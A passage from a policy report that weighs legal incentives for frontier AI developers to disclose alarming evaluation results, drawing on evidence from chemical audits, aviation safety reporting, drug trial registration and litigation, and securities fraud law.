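Developers might exploit the protection by putting their most candid analysis in the report and nowhere else. The bill would also bar governments from using the information to regulate the developer, but let them use it to prevent a risk to public safety. If the Secretary learned that a model could help make a weapon and ordered the developer to restrict the model, a court would have to decide whether the order was regulation or prevention.

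In mid-2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act that didn't offer developers immunity in exchange for disclosure. The draft would have required large developers to report safety incidents while preserving common-law remedies, including product liability claims, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Obernolte and Trahan then turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

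The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident confidentially to the Commerce Department. Officials would have to limit access to people with a specific need to know, though state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports. The reporting provisions would protect the developer's secrets but wouldn't stop anyone from using a report in court. In Ding's model, confidential reporting like this reduces racing between laboratories.

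The bill does give immunity to the organizations that check developers. The largest developers would have to hire federally licensed verifiers, much like Ball's certifiers, to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. If an approved model then caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Without some protection, few organizations might be willing to do the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But a careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its license. The verifiers' reports would also be exempt from federal public records requests.

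The bill would override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports, according to BillTrack50. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees on July 23. The bill had moved no further by September.

### Unreported studies of chemicals

None of these AI proposals has been tried, but American regulators have offered companies similar exchanges for decades. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury. In the early 1990s the maximum fine was $25,000 a day, so a company that reported one study a year late could owe about $9 million. These fines gave companies that found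 old, unreported studies in their files a strong reason not to report them.

In 1991 the EPA offered companies reduced liability through its Compliance Audit Program. Companies that joined searched their files and paid $15,000 for each unreported study of effects on people and $6,000 for each unreported study of any other kind, up to $1 million in total. A company that submitted 167 of the $6,000 studies reached the cap and paid nothing for any more. Companies submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports.

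This large number overstates how many serious dangers companies had hidden. Companies had good reason to submit any doubtful study, because leaving one out risked the full fine later, and a company that had reached the cap paid nothing more to include it. Even so, the law covered evidence of substantial risk, so the program drew in more than paperwork violations.

The audit program missed at least one very important result. In 1981 DuPont had evidence that PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The EPA learned of it in 2001 from a lawyer who was suing the company. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million fine to settle the EPA's claims over this and other unreported information. The program had capped fines but not damages, so the studies most useful to claimants were still expensive to submit. This may help explain why the evidence came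 out through a lawsuit instead, although one case can't show how often that happened.

### The EPA's audit policy

The EPA adopted a broader policy in December 1995. If a company discovers a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly (now within 21 days) and corrects it, the agency waives the part of the fine that reflects the violation's seriousness. It can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious actual harm, and violations that the company reports only after the government has found them.

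*Big Field, Small Potatoes*, a 2004 paper by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, compared the violations that companies disclosed under this policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor. They were more likely to involve missing reports and records, and less likely to involve illegal emissions.

This doesn't prove that companies were hiding serious violations. Ordinary inspections probably concentrate on serious problems, and the policy excludes some of the worst. A company that discovered an illegal emission might also have fixed it without telling anyone, which helps the environment but leaves no record. Still, the study is a good reason not to judge a disclosure program by the number of reports it receives.

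In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if the government had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. Relief seems to have worked best where companies already expected trouble, as one would predict from the example of the $1 billion attack.

Toffel and Short's later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), is more encouraging. After facilities disclosed violations, regulators inspected them less often, and the facilities improved their compliance and had fewer accidental releases of toxic chemicals. This is compatible with Pfaff and Sanchirico's result, because a company that reports a missing form may also be working to prevent larger problems. But the policy may not have caused the improvement, since companies that were already improving may have been more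 willing to disclose violations.

For AI, the comparable danger is that developers would use a safe harbor to admit to late transparency reports and small departures from their frameworks, while keeping the results of their most alarming tests private. A regulator could check for this by comparing what developers disclose with what outside evaluators find.

### Reports from pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

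The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing information from the reports.

A pilot who reports within 10 days also gets limited relief. If the FAA discovers the violation from other evidence, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the license. This relief applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had no recorded violation in the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes aren't protected, and NASA passes them on with the names attached.

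The system has received more than two million reports. Most describe mistakes that hurt nobody, such as flying at the wrong altitude, and the system was designed to collect such reports. A near miss can reveal the same danger as a crash, as United's did in 1974. The reports can't show how common each mistake is, because pilots have more reason to report errors they think a controller noticed.

AI regulators can learn only a limited amount from the success of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Air traffic controllers see many pilot errors on radar, so pilots file reports partly to protect themselves from penalties, whereas outsiders rarely see a developer's internal tests. Developers also have products to sell and competitors to worry about, which pilots reporting an error usually don't. And NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few frontier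 developers that a useful description of a dangerous model would often reveal who made it.

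## Evidence from drug trials

Drug makers, like AI developers, run most of the tests on their own products, and unfavorable results can cost them sales. Journal editors, Congress and state prosecutors have each tried to make drug makers disclose those results, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

### The missing antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. Doctors mostly learn about trials from medical journals. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what the journals had published.

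The files covered 74 trials. FDA reviewers judged 38 of them positive, meaning that the drug had clearly beaten a placebo on the trial's main measure, and companies published 37 of these. The reviewers judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Companies never published 22 of them, published 11 in a way that made the drug look effective, and reported only 3 as failures.

A doctor who read every published article would have thought that 94% of the antidepressant trials were positive, when only 51% were. The articles also exaggerated the drugs' average benefit by about a third. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review that repeats these counts, found selective reporting in research on 40 medical conditions, so the problem wasn't limited to antidepressants.

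Companies differed widely in how much they left unpublished. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the share of trials with unpublished results ranged from zero for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 60% for sertraline (Zoloft) and 67% for bupropion. Some companies probably had fewer failed trials to hide. Staying silent did little harm to any of them because doctors couldn't tell whether an unpublished trial existed, as in Dye's model, where companies may or may not hold evidence.

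### The journal editors' rule

In September 2004 the editors of leading medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would not publish a trial unless its sponsor (the company, university or person responsible for it) had registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling in July 2005 or later. Trials already under way had until September 13, 2005 to register.

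The number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register, rose 73% between May and October 2005, from 13,153 to 22,714. By April 2007 it was more than 40,000. The entries also became more informative. The share of industry entries that didn't properly name the drug fell from 10% in May 2005 to 2% in October. A 1997 law had already required companies to register some trials, but Sim and Detmer (2005) pointed out in *Beyond Trial Registration* that compliance was incomplete.

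Journal editors got companies to register their trials when the law had not, because companies needed journal articles to persuade doctors and an editor could check a registration number in minutes. Registration also required little from sponsors, and they had to do it before they knew whether the results would be embarrassing.

But many editors didn't enforce the rule strictly. French researchers looked at 323 trials published in leading journals in 2008 and found that sponsors had adequately registered fewer than half, meaning before the trial ended and with a clearly stated main outcome. In almost a third of the adequately registered trials, the published outcomes didn't match the registered ones.

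The rule also revealed only that a trial existed, not what it found. Even so, there is some evidence that registration made failures harder to hide. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies had accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that weren't positive (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs.

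In the paper's list of trials, companies accurately reported 6 of the 8 unsuccessful trials that had a registration number and combined the other 2 in one favorable article. They accurately reported only 1 of the 7 without a number and never published the other 6. The sample is very small, and five of the unregistered trials tested one drug, vilazodone, so the difference may reflect that drug's history more than registration.

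In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported a larger change among big US government-funded trials of heart disease treatments. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Ordinary treatment had also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

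### The 2007 reporting law

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of most trials beyond the earliest phase to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, whatever they show, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Sponsors can get more time if the product isn't yet approved. A rule specifying which trials the law covers took effect only in 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018. A federal court ruled in February 2020 that the duty also applies to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

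DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), examined all 4,209 trials they could identify whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 trials (40.9%) and, including late reports, for 2,686 (63.8%). On-time reporting had not improved since July 2018. Among sponsors, the US government did worst, reporting only 31.4% of its trials on time.

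Companies reported results on time more often than universities did, but once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely to leave it unreported. This may be because universities mostly forget, while companies are more often late on purpose. However, the paper doesn't show whether the missing results were unfavorable. In *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), lawyers who advise sponsors say that many sponsors either don't know about the reporting duty or lose track of the deadline.

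Newer figures are better but still poor. The FDA announced in April 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results on the register, and that it had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, attributes the gap to a badly written law that makes it hard to tell which trials are covered. The comparable figure from DeVito and colleagues is 36.2%.

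### Fines that nobody has paid

The maximum fine is $15,107, plus $15,107 for each day the violation continues beyond 30 days after the FDA notifies the sponsor. HHS, the FDA's parent department, set these amounts in its *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026). DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion by September 2019. The FDA had not imposed any fines by November 2026, according to TranspariMED.

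The FDA has sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. By July 2026 it had followed up with only eight formal notices, and its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list listed no fines for any of them. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent letters to two more companies in October.

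The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to start fining trial sponsors. The agency confirmed in its reply that it has the power to do so (FDA, 2024). It refused to use that power more, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings, as Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* explains.

The timing of the fines is also a problem. The daily fine starts only 30 days after a formal notice, so a company can keep a bad result off the register for years, post it when the notice arrives, and owe at most $15,107. With about ten notices for some 3,000 trials with missing results, the chance of getting one seems to be roughly 1 in 300, which makes the expected fine for waiting about $50.

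Most sponsors report anyway, so fear of fines can't be the main reason they do. Companies applying to sell a product have to certify that they have complied with the reporting law, and large sponsors have staff whose job is to meet such deadlines. Lawsuits may also matter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors* warns that missing results could help claimants in discovery. They could also lead to class actions by patients and insurers who paid for a product without knowing about its unfavorable trials, even if the product injured nobody.

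### Paxil

New York used a lawsuit to obtain trial results before federal law required companies to publish them. GlaxoSmithKline had tested its antidepressant Paxil on children and adolescents in the 1990s, with disappointing results. An internal document from 1998 advised staff to manage the release of the data to limit the commercial damage. The *Canadian Medical Association Journal* reported on a leaked copy in early 2004.

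In June 2004, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud. He alleged that the company had published only one of at least five studies of its antidepressant Paxil in young people, and had hidden results suggesting that the drug didn't work for them and might increase suicidal thinking. The company settled in August without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $2.5 million and agreed to publish summaries of its trials in an online register.

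The payment was small compared with American sales of Paxil for young people's mood disorders, which New York estimated at about $55 million in 2002. The register was much more important. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski used it to combine 42 trials of Avandia, the company's diabetes drug, many of them unpublished. They found that patients taking Avandia had 43% higher odds of a heart attack. The FDA restricted the drug in 2010, but began lifting the restrictions in 2013 after a reanalysis of a large trial didn't confirm the danger. The register let outsiders look for a risk that the company had little reason to publicize, although their finding may have been wrong.

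A larger penalty came in 2012, when GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to federal charges that included promoting Paxil for children and failing to report safety data on Avandia to the FDA. It paid $3 billion to settle these and other claims.

### Vioxx

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 to 2004. In March 2000 a large trial called VIGOR found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks or naproxen lowered it.

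That May, Merck executives considered a trial to measure the risk to the heart and decided against it. *The New York Times* later obtained a slide prepared for the meeting, which said that there was no compelling marketing need for the study and that "the implied message is not favorable". Merck seems to have chosen not to learn about a danger, though the slide mentions marketing, not lawsuits.

Merck ran a trial to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. Patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at almost twice the rate of patients taking a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

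| Internal evidence | When Merck had it | When it became public | How it became public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merck's head of research wrote that the heart problems in VIGOR were "clearly there" | March 2000 | November 2004 | *The Wall Street Journal* published internal emails |
| VIGOR patients taking Vioxx had three more heart attacks than the journal article reported | July 2000 | February 2001, and more prominently in December 2005 | The FDA released data that Merck had submitted; the journal's editors later saw a memo obtained in a lawsuit |
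| In two trials on dementia, 34 of 1,069 patients assigned to Vioxx died, compared with 12 of 1,078 assigned to a placebo | April 2001 | April 2008 | Two researchers who had advised claimants' lawyers published company documents from the lawsuits |

In July 2001, the FDA received an analysis of the deaths in the dementia trials. But the analysis left out most deaths that occurred after patients stopped taking the drug, which reduced the difference to 29 deaths on Vioxx against 17 on placebo. Merck denied misleading the agency and said that the deaths showed no pattern suggesting that Vioxx had caused them.

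Discovery revealed much about what Merck had known, but most of the documents came out after the company had stopped selling the drug. Merck withdrew it because of evidence from a clinical trial, not a lawsuit.

In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the Vioxx claims, although it had won most of the cases that went to trial. The settlement was one of the largest in the history of the drug industry, but it was smaller than three years of revenue from Vioxx, which brought in about $2.5 billion a year and more than $7 billion from 2001 to 2003. Merck's profits from the drug were lower than its revenue, and it also paid heavy legal costs and a later federal settlement of $950 million.

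### Sales that depend on the data

The FDA's approval process gives companies a much stronger reason to disclose results than fines do. A company can't sell a new drug until it convinces the agency that the drug works and is safe enough, so it bears the burden of persuasion before anybody is hurt. If missing data delayed a drug like Vioxx by one month, the company would lose about $208 million in sales, compared with about $450,000 for a month of maximum daily fines under the 2007 law.

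Companies also have to submit the plan for a trial to the FDA before they begin it, so the agency can see when they omit a trial or change its main outcome afterward. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* looked at 105 antidepressant trials and found ten that the FDA considered unsuccessful but that journal articles presented as positive. The articles left out unfavorable outcomes or promoted secondary ones, which readers couldn't have discovered without the FDA's files.

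However, a company can satisfy the FDA without telling doctors what its trials found. Turner's studies relied on reviews that the agency publishes for drugs it approves, but few doctors read those reviews. Approval also doesn't produce evidence that the agency never requested. For example, the FDA approved Vioxx without a large trial of its effect on the heart.

The agency has less influence after approval, when the company is already making sales. It lets companies complete some safety studies later, and *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that many of these are behind schedule or overdue. But *Study*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and had published most of the results. Both can be true, since a late study may still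 be finished.

### Buckman and lies to the regulator

An injured patient cannot sue a company under state law for deceiving the FDA, even if the company obtained approval by withholding evidence. The Supreme Court held in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that federal law preempts (overrides) such claims. The claimants said that bone screws in their spines had injured them, and that a consultant had helped the manufacturer get the screws onto the market by lying to the FDA about their intended use.

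The justices reasoned that the FDA has its own powers to investigate and punish fraud, and needs to decide for itself when to use them. They also worried that companies afraid of such lawsuits would submit "a deluge of information that the Agency neither wants nor needs". This is Grossman's concern about excessive disclosure applied to a regulator. The argument is reasonable when the agency actively polices what companies tell it, but much weaker when enforcement is as rare as it has been for trial results.

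*Buckman* doesn't bar claims that a company failed to warn doctors or patients. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a patient sue over an inadequate drug label even though the FDA had approved it. A manufacturer can defeat such a claim by showing that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning, but under *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) it must also show that it had fully informed the agency of the reasons for that warning.

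Michigan put a similar condition in a statute that, from 1996, gave manufacturers of FDA-approved drugs immunity from most injury lawsuits. The immunity did not apply if a manufacturer had withheld or misrepresented information that would have prevented approval. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that, because of *Buckman*, claimants could use this exception only if the FDA itself had found that the company deceived it. As a result, patients could rarely enforce the condition, and manufacturers kept their immunity. Another appeals court disagreed, the Supreme Court split 4–4 on the question in 2008, and Michigan repealed the immunity in 2023. A state that offered AI developers a safe harbor for honest reports to a federal agency could have the same problem enforcing the honesty condition.

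### How far the evidence applies to AI

The editors' rule worked quickly and without fines, which is encouraging for the idea of making AI developers list their tests. But hundreds of patients, doctors and staff know about a drug trial, while a developer can run many AI evaluations in an afternoon on its own computers, try them informally first, and register only those it expects to go well. Developers also don't need a journal's permission to publish, so someone else, perhaps a large customer or an insurer, would have to refuse them something they want if they didn't register their tests.

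The FDA's experience with fines applies more directly. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far larger than the FDA's, but it will have little effect if companies don't expect to pay it. California has the advantage of supervising a handful of large developers instead of thousands of sponsors. But there is no public list of missing AI evaluations, while anyone can look up an overdue drug trial on ClinicalTrials.gov.

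The FDA gets nearly complete data because it can keep a drug off the market, but none of the state laws on frontier AI requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. A requirement to send results to an agency that can't delay a release would probably work more like the 2007 reporting law than like drug approval.

Turner's comparisons also depended on standard trial designs. A drug company states the main outcome in advance and compares the drug with a placebo, so a reviewer can say whether the trial succeeded. An AI evaluation may produce dozens of scores, and there is often no agreed point at which a model fails. Studies that measure how much a model helps novices in biology come closest to drug trials, because they include a comparison group and could fix a main outcome in advance. Regulators could fairly easily adapt the registration rules for drug trials to these studies.

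People who sued over Vioxx had prescriptions showing that they had taken the drug and medical records showing when they fell ill, and clinical trials had estimated how much the drug raised their risk. Causation was still hard to prove. The colon trial found that Vioxx multiplied the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events by 1.92, which means that the drug was responsible for about 48% of those events among its users. On that figure alone, no claimant could show that Vioxx was more likely than not the cause. A hospital attacked by someone using an unknown AI model would usually have much less evidence than these claimants had.

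New York's suit over Paxil is a better model for AI because the state's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, alleged that the drug's maker had misled doctors and didn't have to prove that the drug had injured a particular child. An attorney general could bring a similar case against an AI developer that published reassuring test results and hid alarming ones. Suing a developer that published nothing would be harder.

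## Evidence from securities law

Merck's investors also sued over Vioxx, alleging that the company had misled them about the drug's risk to the heart. In 2016 Merck agreed to pay them $830 million plus legal fees. They did not have to prove that Vioxx had made anyone ill, because they claimed only that they had paid too much for their shares. Investors file roughly 200 or more class actions of this kind in American courts each year, whereas the FDA has yet to fine anyone for an unreported trial. Securities law therefore offers better evidence of how companies behave when hiding bad news is likely to be expensive.

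### The rules for listed companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted Rule 10b-5 in 1942 to forbid fraud in the purchase or sale of securities. Clause (b) prohibits false statements of material fact, and omissions of material facts that make a company's other statements misleading. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

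An investor who sues must also prove that the company meant to deceive or was extremely reckless, and that the deception caused a loss. But investors usually don't have to show that they read the misleading statement. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let courts presume that investors relied on a market price that reflected the statement, unless the company proves otherwise.

The damages a company may owe investors grow the longer it hides a problem. If the problem inflates the share price by $10 and new investors buy two million shares a day, each day of silence can add as much as $20 million in damages. In tort law, delay alone does not add to damages, so a developer that hides a dangerous capability for a year owes nothing if nobody is hurt.

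Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter but narrower. It covers the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the public. The company is strictly liable if the statement, when it took effect, contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the law required. Investors don't have to prove intent or even carelessness. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can escape liability, but they bear the burden of proving that they investigated reasonably. The company can't use that defense, but it can reduce the damages by proving that something other than the falsehood or omission made the price fall. Liability can arise before anyone outside the company has suffered physical harm.

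Congress created a safe harbor for forecasts in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 because it worried that companies were avoiding them for fear of lawsuits. Investors can't win a private suit over a forecast if the company labeled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The safe harbor doesn't cover statements about present or past facts, or forecasts made in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

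The 1995 act also made fraud suits harder to start. Investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must describe facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness, and they generally can't get discovery until the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss. They have much the same difficulty as the hospital that can't see a developer's test results.

### Silence and half-truths

The main authority on silence is the Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids, including a fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur, in large terminals. In 2016 the United Nations capped sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5%, starting in 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the cap in its offering documents (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.*). In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers were renting less storage,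 and its shares fell 41%.

An investor, Moab Partners, argued that Macquarie had broken an SEC rule called Item 303, which requires companies to discuss known trends likely to affect their results. The Supreme Court unanimously held that breaking this rule isn't enough for a private suit under Rule 10b-5(b). The investor must also identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Baker and Dikkers (2024), in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab*, describe these half-truths as statements that are true but leave out a critical qualification. In Justice Sotomayor's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but makes a pure omission if he says nothing.

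Moab had objected that this would give companies broad immunity for fraudulent silence. The Supreme Court replied that investors can still sue over half-truths, and that the SEC can still enforce Item 303. The right to sue over half-truths is less useful to investors when a company stays silent.

Suppose a publicly traded AI developer runs three trials of whether its model helps novices make biological weapons, and one gives an alarming result. If the developer publishes nothing about biology, investors have no claim under Rule 10b-5(b). If it announces that the trials were reassuring, it has probably told a half-truth. It could instead announce that "we take safety seriously", which courts often treat as too vague to mislead anyone. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to avoid specific claims about safety, as did the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI.

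This changes if another law requires the developer to speak. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their risk assessments, and courts can apply Rule 10b-5 to public statements outside SEC filings if investors would be expected to rely on them. A listed developer that left the alarming trial out of its summary could then face a $1 million fine and, if the result would matter to investors, a fraud suit as well.

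Warnings about risk can be half-truths. In March 2018, Google discovered a bug that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. Investors alleged that an internal memo had warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent, Alphabet, didn't mention the bug in its next two quarterly reports and told investors that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the bug that October. A federal appeals court allowed the investors' suit to continue in 2021, partly because a warning that something could happen may mislead people if it already has. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. By the same reasoning, a developer whose models have already broken into real systems risks liability if it tells investors only that they might.

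Section 11 of the Securities Act creates liability for some pure omissions, while Rule 10b-5(b) does not, as the Supreme Court noted in *Macquarie*. But Section 11 covers a pure omission only if the registration statement was required to include the omitted fact. SEC rules require companies to disclose the main risks of an investment and known trends, but have no separate item for the results of dangerous capability evaluations.

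### Early warnings of bad earnings

Douglas Skinner's *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994) was an early test of whether the threat of lawsuits leads companies to disclose bad news. Skinner examined earnings disclosures by 93 randomly chosen Nasdaq companies from 1981 to 1990. Companies warned of about 25% of the quarterly results that contained a large negative surprise, compared with less than 10% of other results. He argued that managers wanted to avoid lawsuits and protect their reputations. This explanation is plausible, but companies still gave no warning of about three quarters of the large negative surprises, and the study can't separate the two motives.

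It is also hard to tell whether warnings protect companies from lawsuits. Companies that expect to be sued have the most reason to warn, so warnings and lawsuits will often appear together even if the warnings help. *Does Disclosure Deter or Trigger Litigation?* (Laura Field, Michelle Lowry and Susan Shu, 2005) compared several dozen companies that investors had sued over earnings news in the late 1990s with similar companies that hadn't been sued. It jointly estimated how the risk of a lawsuit affects disclosure and how disclosure affects the risk of a lawsuit. It found no evidence that warnings triggered lawsuits, and some evidence that they deterred certain kinds. The sample was small, and the method works only if some factor affects either disclosure or lawsuit risk without directly affecting the other, which is difficult to verify.

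*Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (2009), by S. P. Kothari, Susan Shu and Peter Wysocki, suggests that managers on average delayed bad news. It compared share price reactions to good and bad news, using dividend changes over about four decades and managers' earnings forecasts from 1995 to 2002. Prices moved more after bad news, as they would if managers let good news leak early but held back bad news. For example, if good and bad news would each move a share price by 10%, and most of the good news has already leaked, the price might rise only 4% on the day of the announcement. It would fall the full 10% on the announcement of bad news that managers had held back entirely.

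Other explanations are possible, since investors may find bad news more believable. This result is compatible with Skinner's because lawsuits could make companies disclose some bad news earlier than they otherwise would, but still later than good news.

### Silence after a lawsuit

In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk compared what companies disclosed before and after being sued, using 827 class actions over disclosure filed between 1996 and 2005. The companies provided less information after the lawsuits, despite the 1995 safe harbor. Rogers and Van Buskirk concluded that litigation encourages companies to cut back on statements that could later be held against them.

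However, a sued company has usually just had a very bad year. Its business may have become harder to predict, and it may have new managers who prefer not to make forecasts. Later researchers tried to avoid this problem by studying changes in law that affected many companies, whether or not anyone had sued them.

Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states adopted laws that made it harder for shareholders to bring derivative suits, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf. Shareholders had to ask the board to bring the suit first, and boards almost always refuse to sue their own members. In *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (2018), Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang compared companies before and after their state's change with companies whose law stayed the same. After the change, companies issued more earnings forecasts, filed more voluntary reports and wrote longer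 discussions of their results.

Joel Houston, Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Lai Wei found nearly the opposite in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2019). They studied legal changes that affected securities class actions, including a 1999 decision that made fraud suits harder to bring in the western states, and compared forecasts by the affected companies with forecasts by companies elsewhere. Companies issued fewer forecasts when the risk of a lawsuit fell and more when it rose, and forecasts of bad news accounted for most of the effect.

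### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the type of lawsuit. An early warning can reduce the damages in a securities class action, because fewer people buy shares at the inflated price. It protects directors much less in a derivative suit, where shareholders often complain about how the directors ran the company. More disclosure may just give those shareholders more material for their complaints. Bourveau and his colleagues also suggest that companies disclosed more to make up for the weaker discipline that lawsuits imposed.

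The studies also measure different kinds of news. In a 2002 paper, Stephen Baginski, John Hassell and Michael Kimbrough compared American companies with Canadian ones, which faced fewer shareholder lawsuits. The Canadian companies issued more forecasts, but tended to do so when profits were rising. American companies were more likely to issue them when profits were falling. So a greater threat of lawsuits may reduce the total number of disclosures but increase the share that contain bad news, which could be a good trade-off for AI safety.

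Nearly all of this research concerns forecasts. A manager who predicts next year's profit may be wrong, and can avoid that risk by staying silent. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that 523 technology and drug companies issued more forecasts after the 1995 safe harbor took effect, as one would expect if fear of honest mistakes had kept them quiet. An evaluation result is different because the developer already knows it. Unlike a prediction that nobody will misuse a model, a statement that the model completed 14 of 20 steps in a simulated attack can't become false later. The evidence that lawsuits discourage forecasts is therefore a poor reason to expect that they would discourage developers from reporting test scores.

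A company that hides poor sales usually has to report them within three months, so it mainly chooses when investors learn the bad news, whereas an AI developer that hides an evaluation result may never have to reveal it. If companies warn early because they know the truth is about to come out, the evidence from securities lawsuits will overstate how much disclosure AI lawsuits would produce.

### When no news is good news

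*No News Is Good News* (2016), by Iván Marinovic and Felipe Varas, offers a theoretical explanation for some of the conflicting results. In their model, a company's value changes over time, and only its managers can observe it. Disclosure is costly, and a company that hides bad news may be sued.

In a simplified version with AI developers, suppose 80 of 100 developers have safe models, worth 100 each to their customers, and 20 have dangerous models, worth 0. Publishing proof that a model is safe or dangerous costs 10. Without liability, the safe developers publish and keep 90, and customers conclude that the silent ones are dangerous. Now suppose a dangerous developer that stays silent expects to pay 120 in damages. Even if customers think it is safe and pay 100, it ends up with −20, so it would rather publish and lose 10. Customers can then assume that a silent developer is safe, so the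 safe developers stop publishing and receive the full 100.

Liability has reduced the number of disclosures from 80 to 20, although customers can tell the safe models from the dangerous ones with or without it. A researcher who counted disclosures would wrongly conclude that liability had made developers less transparent. People defending hospitals would be better off, because developers of dangerous models now publish what those models can do. Before, those developers stayed silent, and defenders could infer only that something was wrong.

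Companies also tend to disclose bad news just when a lawsuit is most likely, so disclosure can seem to cause lawsuits. Marinovic and Varas conclude that strict liability for hiding bad news can be an efficient way to inform investors, particularly if disclosure would hurt a company by helping its competitors. This conclusion is encouraging for frontier AI, where a developer's warnings may inform its rivals.

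The result depends on hidden news coming out often enough. If the expected damages in the example were only 5, dangerous developers would stay silent and safe ones would go back to publishing. Customers would also have to know that the threat of damages was real, or they would have no reason to trust a developer that stayed silent.

### Anthropic's registration statement

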